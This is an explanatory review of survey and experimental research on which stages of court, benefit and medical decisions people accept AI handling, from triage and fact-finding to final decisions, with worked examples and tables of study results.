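# Which stages of a decision people accept handing to AI, and why

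## What are the stages of a decision, and what does it mean to accept AI in one of them?

Courts, hospitals and government offices decide things about people in steps. Somebody sorts the incoming cases, gathers the facts, works out what they mean, proposes an outcome, settles on one and carries it out. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do some or all of the work at each step. *Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) gives the example of Wisconsin, where judges use algorithms to derive recommended criminal sentences. Norway's immigration directorate goes further and approves some residence and citizenship applications with no caseworker involved, according to *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024). Psychologists, lawyers and political scientists have run surveys and experiments on what the public thinks of such uses. In many of these studies, people compare a human with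 a machine. In others, they judge the steps separately, because a person who would let software collect the documents in her court case may not want it to choose the verdict.

### One claim, from form to payment

Housing benefit helps people in Britain on low incomes pay their rent. Local councils run it under the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry in charge of benefits. Councils processed 110,000 new claims in the first three months of 2026, according to DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 8/2026 lite* (2026). Suppose one came from Maureen, a fictional 71-year-old whose pension no longer covers the rent on her two-bedroom flat.

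Maureen fills in a form on the council's website. Before an officer reads it, software may give it a risk score, based on statistics about which types of claim tend to go wrong, and the score determines which checks she faces. Councils call this risk-based verification. Cherwell District Council (2025) proposed renewing its policy for 2025/26, and Reading Borough Council has used this approach since June 2010, according to the minutes in its *Housing Benefit & Council Tax Support Scheme*. The scoring is a form of triage, which means sorting cases by urgency or priority to decide who gets attention first and sometimes who gets it at all.

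The next stage is fact-finding. An officer collects Maureen's bank statements, tenancy agreement and pension details, and then has to draw conclusions from them. Her nephew sleeps in the second bedroom four nights a week, so the officer must decide whether he lives there. If he does, the council may have to reduce the award.

Once the facts are settled, a program calculates a weekly amount. This amount is a recommendation while an officer can still reject it. It becomes the final decision when the council adopts it and writes to Maureen, and it binds her unless she appeals. Implementation means paying the money into her account and making later adjustments. This stage is already partly automatic in some places. Dover District Council, for example, uses incoming data files to update some accounts, and data links with the ministry for the yearly uprating of benefits.

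Maureen's claim can go back to triage after she starts receiving money. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020), a circular to councils, describes a risk model that ranked live claims every month by the probability that the claimant's circumstances had changed. DWP marked the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country, and participating councils had to fully review half of their share. In an earlier pilot with 16 councils, 64% of the reviews of high-risk claims changed the award, against 22% for medium-risk claims. The ranking was therefore informative, but more than a third of the high-risk claimants reviewed in the pilot went through a review that left their award unchanged.

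### The four-stage model

Researchers who study the stages of a decision often use a model from engineering. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The model has four stages. Information acquisition means gathering, filtering and prioritising data. Information analysis means interpreting the data and making inferences or predictions from them. Decision selection means ranking the choices and picking one. Decision implementation means carrying out the choice, which for a judge might be writing up the verdict.

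Each stage also has a level of automation, meaning how much of the work a machine does. Barysė and Sarel applied the model in a survey about courts in Lithuania, using five levels: manual, low, intermediate, high and full. The table shows their low and full levels beside Maureen's claim.

| Stage | In Maureen's claim | Low automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting bank statements and the tenancy agreement | The computer gathers and displays information and offers filters | The computer gathers, filters and prioritises information without displaying any |
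| Information analysis | Working out her income and whether the nephew lives there | The computer analyses and predicts; a human interprets | The computer reaches an interpretation that no human sees |
| Decision selection | Choosing the weekly amount | Human and computer both rank the options; the human's ranking comes first | The computer makes the final ranking and does not display it |
| Decision implementation | Paying the money | The computer acts after a human approves | The computer acts and allows no human intervention |

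Each stage of a decision can be automated to a different level. A council could fully automate document collection and leave the choice of award to an officer, or the reverse, so "using AI for benefits" may describe very different arrangements. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation replaces some human work and also changes the work that remains. For example, an officer who receives a finished summary of Maureen's finances has a different job from one who reads her bank statements.

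Fact-finding corresponds to the first two stages of the model. Recommendation and final decision both fall under decision selection, with no firm line between them. Part of the difference appears only at implementation. At the low level, the software pays Maureen after an officer approves. At the intermediate level, the officer has a limited time to veto the payment before it goes out. At the high level, the software acts first and the officer can reverse the result afterwards. If a human final say means the power to override the AI before a decision takes effect, it exists only at the low and intermediate levels. In a survey question, "with human oversight" could refer to any of the three levels.

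### Why triage fits the model badly

In the model, filtering and prioritising are part of information acquisition, the earliest stage and the one that looks most clerical. Software that sorts claims would therefore count as organising the officer's work. But for Maureen, a high score can mean finding more papers and waiting longer while her rent falls due.

The four-stage model doesn't fit triage well, because it follows a single case from beginning to end, whereas triage compares cases and divides something scarce among them, usually officials' time. Triage is also a small but complete decision within the larger one. The scoring software takes data from Maureen's form, estimates a risk, picks a category and routes the claim, which covers all four stages, possibly without a human at any of them. Anyone who looks only at the larger decision will miss this and see an officer in charge who had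 a little help at the start.

The British Home Office used this reasoning to defend a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels between 2015 and 2020, with nationality as one factor. Officers examined applicants in the higher-risk groups more closely. When a migrants' welfare organisation and a law firm challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office answered that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", as Palmiotto recounts. Yet applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused. In August 2020, before a court could hear the case, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool.

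The European Commission has called automated case management low-risk, arguing that officials who receive unsuitable cases will pass them on. That seems right for software like the kind Britain used after Brexit to match residents' applications to caseworkers by skill and experience, but not for hospital triage, where a patient coded green who should have been red may come to harm before anybody notices. It also seems wrong for the Home Office's tool for detecting sham marriages, where a red rating could lead to interviews and house visits, or delay a wedding by up to seventy days. The risk depends on whether the sorting changes only who handles the case or also what the person goes through, and on whether anyone can catch a mistake in time. Surveys find low support for medical triage by AI, which suggests that people see it as more than an administrative task.

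Lawyers have met the same problem in Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The article restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), ask where the decision lies when a process has several stages. An early automated step can rule out outcomes before the human at the end sees the file. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing their article for the online law journal Jotwell, thought that the law's focus on the last step was perhaps the most significant difficulty they raise, since earlier steps shape the final decision-maker's options.

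The EU's Court of Justice has since moved partly towards their view. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in a bank's choice to lend. Palmiotto points out that the evidence in that case showed that the bank had little discretion, and expects the test to be harder to apply where officials also weigh other factors.

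Binns and Veale also note that automation can be selective. The Norwegian system, for example, issues approvals by computer and sends everyone else to a caseworker. No single level of automation describes the whole process, because only some cases reach a human. For applicants approved automatically, sorting and the final decision are practically the same event.

### What "accepting" AI means

Most research on acceptance measures perceived legitimacy or something close to it. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that its decisions deserve to be followed. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) traces two versions of the idea. For the sociologist Mark Suchman, legitimate actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of a society. The psychologist Tom Tyler defines legitimacy more narrowly, as people's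 feeling that they are obliged to obey an authority whatever they personally stand to gain. A survey respondent who reads about somebody else's benefit claim can easily judge whether the process was proper, but she is not being asked to obey the decision.

Legitimacy is easy to confuse with trust, fairness and compliance. Maureen may trust the council's software to get the sums right and still think that a person ought to decide. She may find the procedure fair, because everybody answers the same questions, but object that nobody authorised a software company to design it. If the council demands money back, she may comply because she fears a court summons, without believing that the demand is legitimate.

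Moral justification is different because it does not depend on what Maureen or anyone else believes. A system that wrongly cuts off thousands of tenants could be popular, while Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, warn that the public may reject a system that works well, openly and fairly. Martin and Waldman explicitly say that measuring perceptions of algorithmic decisions is not a defence of making them.

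The wording of a question determines which of these things the study measures. Barysė and Sarel asked which level of automation "would best ensure the fairest verdict in most cases", which measures beliefs about outcomes. A respondent could answer "high" and still believe that a court has no right to use that much automation.

Starke and Lünich divide legitimacy further, using a scheme from political science that Fritz Scharpf began with two dimensions and Vivien Schmidt and others extended to three. Input legitimacy concerns whether citizens take part and whether those in power respond to them. Throughput legitimacy concerns what happens between input and result, including how open and accountable the process is. Output legitimacy concerns what the decisions achieve. People judge output by whether a policy reaches its goals and also by whether they like it, and these two judgments can differ.

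AI raises a separate doubt on each dimension. Maureen had no influence over what counts as a risky claim (input). She probably cannot follow how the software arrived at her score, and may not know whom to blame for a mistake (throughput). She may also doubt that it picks out the right claims (output). Better accuracy would address only the last doubt.

Research on procedural justice covers the middle dimension in more detail. Tyler and fellow psychologist Allan Lind asked why people accept decisions that go against them, and argued that how people are treated during the process matters a great deal. Fair treatment includes voice (the chance to give your side before the decision is made), neutrality (the authority applies the same rules to everyone and goes by the facts), and respect (courtesy and recognition of people's rights). Martin and Waldman summarise Tyler's work as showing that even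 people who came out worse were willing to comply if the process had been fair.

Two accounts of why voice matters have different implications for AI. On the instrumental account, Maureen wants to explain about her nephew because doing so may raise her award. On the relational account, she wants a hearing because it shows that the council regards her as somebody who counts. Software that makes full use of what she types could satisfy the first wish, but it is much less clear whether it could satisfy the second.

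### How the experiments work

A vignette experiment gives people a short description of a case and asks them to rate it. Half might read that an officer decided Maureen's claim and half that software did, with every other word the same. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in average ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the change of decision-maker. A factorial vignette varies several features at once. Martin and Waldman ran nine surveys of this type to compare the effects of the decision's importance, the safeguards around the algorithm, the data it used and the outcome.

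In a conjoint experiment, people usually see two arrangements side by side and choose one. The arrangements vary in features such as who decides, how long the decision takes and how often mistakes occur, and a computer sets each feature at random. The researcher then compares how often people choose arrangements with and without a given feature. If people chose arrangements with a human final say 60% of the time and those without it 40% of the time, that feature would raise an arrangement's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points, averaged over the other features.

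People who rate a single arrangement have to supply their own standard of comparison, which may be an ideal officer or a bad one they have dealt with. When they choose between arrangements, they can judge each against the other. An error rate of 4%, for example, means little alone but is easier to judge next to a rate of 8%. But a forced choice shows only which arrangement a respondent prefers, and she might refuse both if she could. The Lithuanian survey used another format, in which each respondent picked a level of automation for each of the four stages, one page at a time. Those answers show whether the same person treats the stages differently, but not what she would give up to keep a human at one of them, because the survey didn't require any trade-offs.

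## Which stages of a court case do people think AI should handle?

### A drop after the first stage

Barysė and Sarel surveyed 269 people in Lithuania in May and June 2021 and found that they wanted more automation in gathering information for a court case than in the three later stages. For each stage, respondents picked the level of automation they thought most likely to produce the fairest verdict. About 40% picked the intermediate level for gathering information, at which the computer collects material, offers filters and highlights what is relevant for the judge. Only 17% to 21% picked the intermediate level for analysis, decision selection and implementation, and the most common choice for those stages was a low level.

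On a scale from 1 (manual) to 5 (fully automated), Barysė and Sarel's respondents preferred a level of automation 0.50 points lower for analysis than for acquisition, 0.56 lower for selection and 0.52 lower for implementation. These regression estimates hardly changed when Barysė and Sarel accounted for respondents' age, gender, profession, court experience and attitudes to technology.

In the Lithuanian answers, the preferred level of automation falls by half a point after the acquisition stage and then stays flat. The three later stages differ by at most 0.06 of a point, which could easily be due to chance. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that people become steadily more wary as a case approaches its outcome, because they would then accept more automation in interpreting the evidence than in choosing the verdict. A sample of this size could miss a slight decline across the later stages,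 but probably not one as large as the first drop.

Respondents' views on the fairness of using AI shifted partway through fact-finding. They distinguished collecting the material in a case from working out what it means, which they treated much like deciding the case. A court that said it was using AI "to establish the facts" could therefore mean something respondents thought fair or something they thought unfair.

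Barysė and Sarel found this surprising, because one might expect people to trust algorithms more with analysis than with collection. They suggest that respondents were familiar with search engines, which collect information and have improved over time. They also suggest that people may suspect judges of forming an opinion early and then looking only for evidence that supports it, in which case a machine might collect evidence more fairly. The survey didn't test either explanation.

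The wording of the levels may explain the step more simply. At the acquisition stage, "intermediate" means the computer highlights information and the judge still does all the thinking. At analysis, it means the computer interprets the data while a human watches for problems. At selection, the computer ranks the possible outcomes and shows its reasons, and at implementation, a human has a limited time to veto. Someone applying one rule, that a computer may help but a human must do the judging, would choose intermediate for acquisition and low for everything else. We can't tell from the answers whether people were applying a rule like this or had a separate opinion about each stage.

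Under "low", the computer still makes predictions and ranks the possible outcomes, so choosing it is far from refusing AI. People who gave these answers were content to have AI involved throughout the case, provided it didn't take the lead.

About a fifth of the respondents, some 53 people, worked in law. They gave much the same answers as everyone else for acquisition, analysis and selection, but wanted less automation at implementation, which for a judge includes writing up the verdict. Their preferred level there was a further 0.29 points lower. Barysė and Sarel suggest that lawyers may know from experience how much judgment this stage takes, or may want to protect their income, since clients pay them to influence what the judge writes. Because the survey included so few lawyers, the estimate is only about twice its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty), so it would be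 unwise to rely on it until somebody repeats the survey.

The researchers used a convenience sample, recruiting people they could easily reach. They advertised on a legal news site and in Facebook groups, emailed legal scholars and older people attending university courses, and asked lawyers and judges to pass the invitation on. More than half of the respondents had been to court as witnesses, litigants, lawyers or in another role. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many Lithuanians favour intermediate automation. The difference between the stages is more reliable, because the same people answered for all four, and an unusually tech-friendly group would tend to favour more automation at every stage. But it could still be misleading if, for example, people who know the courts distinguish more sharply between the stages than others do.

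Many respondents probably had no clear picture of software that could read a case file and write a judgment. The survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and respondents' average knowledge of legal technology was 1.76 on a five-point scale where 1 meant knowing absolutely nothing.

### Does taking advice from AI cost a judge legitimacy?

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether people think less of a judge who receives a recommendation from software but still makes the final decision.

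*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) found that using AI slightly lowered a judge's perceived legitimacy. The 1,800 participants were Americans recruited online, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White people. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. Average legitimacy on a five-point scale was 3.32 in the version where the judge relied entirely on expertise, 3.24 where the judge combined expertise with an AI tool, and 3.14 where the judge relied entirely on the tool.

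Assistance thus lowered scores by 0.08 of a point, or about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). The effect may be so small partly because most of the questions concerned judges in general, such as whether they are fair and impartial. A short story about one judge is unlikely to change anybody's view of the whole profession.

Fine and colleagues also had participants choose words that fitted the story, including positive ones like "honesty" and negative ones like "biased". Each score was the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones. The judge who relied on expertise scored 7.2, the one who also used AI scored 5.6, and the one who relied on the tool alone scored 1.4. Participants marked the judge down for using AI alongside expertise, but much more for relying on it alone. They were also harsher on total reliance in sentencing (0.8)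 than in bail decisions (2.1).

Two 2026 studies found that AI assistance did not generally make decisions seem less fair than those made by a human alone. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, 2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People thought an algorithm deciding alone was less fair than a human, but this gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final authority. Demir, Rose and colleagues (*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, 2026) found a similar pattern among 264 people, who rated AI judges lower than human judges on procedural fairness and interactional fairness (how fairly a decision-maker treats people). They rated a human and AI deciding together about the same as a human.

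Demir and colleagues may have found no negative effect because their sample was too small. If they divided their participants evenly among the three kinds of judge, each group had about 88 people. An experiment that small would detect a negative effect as modest as the one on Fine and colleagues' legitimacy ratings only about one time in four. But a small sample can't explain the results of Chen and colleagues, who had more than four times as many participants as Fine and colleagues.

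Differences between the tools described in the experiments don't seem to explain the different results. If people object more as a tool's role grows, the judges in Fine and colleagues' stories would have to rely on AI more than the humans in Chen and colleagues' hybrid procedure, but they seem to rely on it less. Fine and colleagues' assisted judge consulted a tool and also used expertise, whereas Chen and colleagues' algorithm proposed an outcome that a human reviewed. Chen and colleagues even found that the gap closed when the human review was minimal.

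A British experiment also suggests that the size of the AI's role is a weak explanation for the conflict between the experiments. Hüning, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2022) asked 2,864 people about AI as a support tool in criminal courts, and varied how much authority the tool had over the decision. This made no significant difference to attitudes, and neither did whether the tool gave priority to avoiding discrimination or to using more information. Only the transparency of its code had a significant effect. The experiments could still conflict because one group of participants imagined a more transparent tool than another.

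The description of the human judge used for comparison may matter more. Fine and colleagues described theirs as relying fully on "expertise", which is also praise. A judge who also needs a tool may seem a little less expert by comparison. Chen and colleagues compared their hybrid procedure simply with a decision by a human. An experiment could test whether this difference matters by trying both descriptions of the human judge on similar participants. The two studies also used different measures. Chen and colleagues measured the perceived fairness of the decision-making, whereas Fine and colleagues' legitimacy scale mixed opinions of one judge with opinions of judges in general.

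So far, AI advice to a judge seems to reduce people's approval modestly or not at all. People object much more consistently to leaving everything to AI. They did so even in Fine and colleagues' experiment, where a human judge was still the one relying on the tool.

These ratings don't show how many people would allow the tool at all. People who would rather ban the software could still give a judge 3.24 out of 5. In 2018, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about computer-generated risk scores for people up for parole, and 42% found them acceptable while 56% did not, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes. Barysė and Sarel would class these scores as low automation of analysis, because a human interprets the prediction. So most of the Americans surveyed objected to something close to the arrangement that Lithuanians most often thought fairest.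 The countries and questions differ, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that people accept the option they rate fairest.

### When AI decides the whole case

Most of the evidence on fully automated judges concerns entire cases, so it provides little information about individual stages. It does show whether people's objection to AI making the final decision depends on what the court has to decide.

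*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) used a case in which a judge has little to do. Participants imagined that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce. Some read a simple version, with costs and property shared equally. Others read a version with technical complications, such as a mortgage, an inheritance and unequal shares, or one with emotional complications, such as the spouse's mental health problems. Either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would handle the case.

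Even here, people preferred the human judge, although they expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper. In the second and larger of the two experiments, with 1,214 Americans, average trust was 6.6 out of 9 for the human and 5.7 for the algorithm. The gap was wider for willingness to take the case to court, at 8.3 out of 11 for the human and 5.4 for the algorithm.

Emotional complications in a case lowered trust in the algorithm, but technical ones did not. Both kinds lowered trust in the human judge somewhat, so the gap between human and machine was narrower in a technically complicated divorce than in an emotional one. This fits the idea that people think machines can reason but can't understand feelings. The effect was much smaller than the overall preference for a human, though, and it didn't extend to willingness to go to court. A court that used AI judges only for technical disputes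 would probably still meet most of the resistance to them.

German respondents were less resistant to AI in a dispute over a rented home. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 488 people in June 2025, with quotas to match the population by age, gender and education. Respondents read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each consulted generative AI about their rights, failed to agree and went to court, where another AI tool mediated without a human judge. They then rated whether the benefits of each use outweighed the risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.29 for legal consultation and 3.28 for mediation.

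These people seemed to see no difference between asking a chatbot for advice and letting AI settle the dispute. But the EU's AI Act treats mediation of this kind as high-risk and consultation as lower risk. The ratings also seem to conflict with the Lithuanian step, since AI had moved from informing people to resolving their case.

But differences between the two surveys could explain this. Kieslich and colleagues use "mediation" for anything from a suggested settlement to a binding ruling, so some respondents may have pictured a proposal that the tenant could refuse. Consultation is something the parties do for themselves before the court gets involved, and a bad answer at that stage can make a tenant lose the case. The question was also about benefits and risks, not about who has the right to decide, so a person could think AI mediation would save a lot of time and still want a judge.

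Respondents rated AI about the same for consultation and mediation, but their reasons differed. Their biggest worry in both was that AI would make mistakes. The lack of a human element came second for mediation, ahead of doubts about the system's data and knowledge, but third for consultation. The main attraction was help with documents and legal options in consultation, and saving time in mediation. One respondent argued that AI could not fully grasp the emotional and social sides of a conflict, which is close to what Yalcin and colleagues found for an emotionally complicated divorce case.

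### Black, Hispanic and White Americans

There are good reasons to expect Black Americans to be either more or less accepting of AI in court than White Americans. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults said the courts and the police treat Black people less fairly than White people. Someone who expects a judge to be biased might welcome a tool that limits the judge's discretion. But the tool may have learned from past decisions by the same courts, and risk-scoring tools have wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants.

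In Fine and colleagues' study, Black participants rated judges as more legitimate (3.30 on average) than White (3.21) or Hispanic participants (3.19) did. But these averages cover all three kinds of judge, including the one who used no AI, and the effect of AI on legitimacy did not differ significantly between the groups. The figures therefore only partly support the paper's conclusion that Black participants trusted AI-assisted decisions more and thought them fairer.

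The ratings of procedural justice, again on a five-point scale, are more complicated:

| Participants | Bail: expertise | Bail: expertise and AI | Bail: AI only | Sentence: expertise | Sentence: expertise and AI | Sentence: AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.09 | 3.59 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| Hispanic | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.44 | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| White | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.15 | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.21 |

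Black participants rated the judge who combined expertise with AI no higher than White participants did, for either bail or sentencing. Their ratings stood out only for the sentencing judge who relied entirely on AI, whom they rated much higher than the other groups did. For bail, they gave the same kind of judge the lowest rating in the table. Each figure comes from about 100 people, and it is hard to see why a community would welcome total reliance on AI in sentencing but object to it in bail, so some of this pattern is probably noise.

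Chen and colleagues found that human review of an algorithm's recommendation closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. This may be because a judge's oversight is less reassuring to people who distrust judges. In the table, Black participants' ratings for sentencing fit this explanation, since they rated the AI-assisted judge below the one who left everything to AI, but their ratings for bail contradict it.

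Other evidence is just as mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judging more than the majority did, although people overall still preferred human judges. In Germany, Kieslich and colleagues found that thinking the legal system unfair, or having often experienced discrimination, made no significant difference to how favourably people viewed legal AI. Their views did depend on whether they thought AI itself was fair.

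In all three groups in Fine and colleagues' experiment, people who thought that judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves, and the link was strongest among Black participants. Fine and colleagues take this as a sign that endorsement by judges could build public trust. The link could also arise because people who like AI assume that judges do too. The experiment varied how judges used AI but did not randomly assign beliefs about how much judges trusted it, so it can't separate these explanations.

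Together, the results don't show that Black Americans are generally either more or less open to AI in court. Opinions seem to depend on political views as well as race, and on whether the AI would replace a judge or advise one.

### What judges use AI for

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, asked judges what they do with AI. They drew a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 serving federal judges in the United States, from bankruptcy courts up to courts of appeals, and 112 replied in December 2025. About 62% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so every week or more often. The 110 judges who answered a question about specific tasks could select as many as applied:

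| Task | Share of judges using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Each 1.8% figure represents two judges. The questionnaire didn't define "make decisions", so these two may have meant anything from scheduling a hearing to ruling on a motion. Jaitley and colleagues also put 10.9% of judges in a broader "decision making" category, but this includes judges who use AI to prepare questions for a hearing, so it doesn't mean that one judge in nine lets AI decide.

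The sample was random, but judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer, and some may not have wanted to admit using it. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Fifteen judges said they didn't use AI in their work after reporting earlier in the survey that they used one of the listed tools at least rarely. The gap between legal research and making decisions is too large for these problems to explain, but they could change the order of the tasks near the bottom of the table.

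Searching for relevant case law counts as information acquisition in the four-stage model, so judges use AI most at the stage where the Lithuanian public thought automation was fairest. But judges may use it there because it is built into their search tools, rather than because they have a view about which stages a human should control. Publishers have added AI to the research services that courts already use, and Westlaw's AI tool was the most widely used in the survey.

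Judges may also be willing to use AI for research because they can catch its mistakes in time. AI tools sometimes invent cases. One judge described a clerk's experiment in which 10 of the 11 cases cited by an AI tool were fake, and one told the researchers that an invented case in a published opinion would mean seriously considering resignation. But a judge can easily look up a citation before relying on it.

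Whether a document has legal effect also seems to matter. Eight judges used AI to draft letters, emails and other documents outside their cases, but only two used it for orders, opinions and other filed documents. These tasks need similar writing skills, but an order is legally binding. Some judges who allow AI in their chambers make the same distinction, including one who firmly prohibits using it to generate the content of orders or opinions. The Lithuanian lawyers were also most cautious about implementation, which includes writing the verdict. Both groups are small, but the results suggest that legal professionals see writing a judgment as part of judging.

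This line may already be moving. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges are increasingly exploring AI for drafting jury instructions and procedural histories. Jury instructions are filed documents, and jurors use them to reach a verdict. Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli had recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that came up.

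### Evidence, research and writing

"Fact-finding" in court can mean searching 40 hours of police video for an arrest or deciding whether the officer in it is telling the truth. Most surveys don't separate these very different jobs. The judges' survey separates research from drafting but puts searching documents and asking questions about them in one category.

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice* (2025) comes closer to separating these jobs, though from the viewpoint of public defenders, the lawyers who represent people who can't afford one. Based on the defenders' accounts, it divides their work into five parts: evidence investigation, legal research and writing, courtroom representation, communication with clients, and defence strategy. The researchers had expected AI to be useful mainly for legal research and writing, but most participants also saw potential in evidence investigation,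 and some offices already used AI to go through the material that prosecutors hand over.

Defenders have reason to want this help, since a single case can include body-camera footage, audio recordings and police reports. One participant said that a program had saved two hours by showing where to fast-forward in a recording. But the defenders did not want the software to assess the evidence. They said that they would always check its output, and that a human still guided the thinking. The Lithuanian respondents made a similar distinction, accepting more automation in finding the material than in deciding what it meant.

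## Which stages of medical care do people accept AI in, and why is triage different?

### What patients in Aachen approved of

Patients at a German hospital were much more willing to have AI help with a diagnosis than to have it decide who is seen first. In *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 198 people who came to the University Hospital in Aachen for MRI scans between December 2022 and October 2023. The patients ticked all the uses of AI they favoured from a list.

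| Use of AI | Share of patients in favour |
|---|---|
| Diagnostics | 87.2% |
| Therapy (at least one of the next two) | 73.1% |
| Support during procedures | 64.7% |
| Treatment decisions | 54.5% |
| Triage (at least one of the next two) | 28.2% |
| Setting the order of patients | 25.0% |
| Selecting patients | 17.3% |
| None of these | 10.3% |

AI had the least support in triage, where it would select patients, even though triage usually comes before diagnosis and treatment. In the Lithuanian court survey, by contrast, people wanted the most automation at the earliest stage, when the court gathers information. If patients thought about medicine in the same way, triage would be one of the stages where they accept AI more readily.

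The sample was narrow. All the patients had a planned scan at the same hospital, so they judged triage as people who already had an appointment. People with a migration background or little schooling were also underrepresented compared with the surrounding state. Baldus and colleagues added the question about uses after the first 37 patients had finished, so at most 161 people answered it. Chance could move each figure by five to eight percentage points, far too little to explain the 59-point gap between diagnostics and triage.

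The survey's wording is a bigger problem. Baldus and colleagues conclude that patients reject AI in triage, but patients may also have left the box blank because they had no opinion or didn't understand the item. When asked about AI in medicine generally, 36% of patients chose "I don't know" and only 3% opposed it.

Patients may also have imagined a larger role for AI in triage than in diagnosis. A separate question offered three ways of using AI in diagnosis, all with the doctor making the diagnosis. Almost half of the patients wanted the doctor to consult the AI only when unsure, a third to always take it into account, and 19% to decide independently of it. Patients therefore probably took "diagnostics" to mean a doctor assisted by AI. The questionnaire didn't describe a similar arrangement for triage, so some patients may have imagined software running the queue alone.

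### Fear, rationing and competition between patients

Baldus and colleagues suggest that people fear triage and understand it poorly. They cite an earlier survey by Seibert and colleagues, in which about a third of respondents didn't know why some patients who arrived later saw a doctor sooner. People who already find triage hard to understand may not want to add a machine that is also hard to understand. In Aachen, patients who thought they knew more about AI were more likely to accept it in triage, but this link disappeared when the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

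Some of the other answers don't fit this explanation well. About 81% of patients wanted to know if AI was involved in diagnostics, but only 45% wanted to know if it decided the order in which patients were seen. If AI triage were especially frightening, people would presumably want at least as much warning about it as about AI diagnostics. A general dislike of AI doesn't explain the result either, because 73% of the patients who favoured AI in medicine still left triage blank.

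Health workers know how triage works, and few rule out using AI for it. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* reports a survey of 151 health and IT professionals between May 2024 and February 2025. Only 8 of the 82 health workers said AI could play no role in emergency triage. Familiarity with triage may make people more open to AI, but saying AI can play no role is a much stronger position than leaving a box blank. The researchers also recruited through professional networks, where people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

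Another possibility is that patients dislike rationing, whoever does it. The Aachen survey can't test this because it had no questions about triage by humans. In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) compared human and AI decision-makers in an experiment with 478 North Americans. Participants imagined being patients in two or three short stories. In some, a health professional or an "AI healthcare app" tried to diagnose an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer. In others, the same kind of decision-maker granted or refused them a kidney or a ventilator. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate it was for that decision-maker to decide.

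| Outcome for the patient | Human decides | AI decides | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives a diagnosis | 5.45 | 4.55 | 0.90 |
| Receives no diagnosis | 5.28 | 3.84 | 1.44 |
| Gets the kidney or ventilator | 4.92 | 4.28 | 0.64 |
| Doesn't get it | 4.61 | 3.66 | 0.95 |

Even when a human decided, participants rated allocation about 0.6 points lower than diagnosis, so some of the resistance to AI triage may be resistance to rationing. But they rated the AI only about 0.2 points lower for allocation than for diagnosis, a much smaller difference than the one in Aachen.

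Triage also ranks patients against each other, which diagnosis normally doesn't. A patient may accept the risk of a machine misreading her scan but resent it putting someone else ahead of her. Formosa and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and Bartels, who found that people expect AI to allocate resources to maximise total benefit and object to the trade-offs this involves.

In the experiment by Formosa and colleagues, AI's disadvantage against a human averaged 0.8 points in allocating kidneys and ventilators and 1.2 points in diagnosis. Chance might explain this difference, so the results don't show that people mind AI less in allocation, but they do count against the idea that competition between patients makes people mind it much more. However, the stories put the reader in the place of a single patient, so the rival for the kidney may have seemed remote.

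Patients compete for donated livers, since a liver that goes to one patient can't go to another. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) asked 172 people in Britain about using AI to allocate livers. They found that 69% considered it at least slightly acceptable, compared with 84% for AI in medicine generally. Competition for an organ may therefore reduce support for AI, but most respondents still accepted its use.

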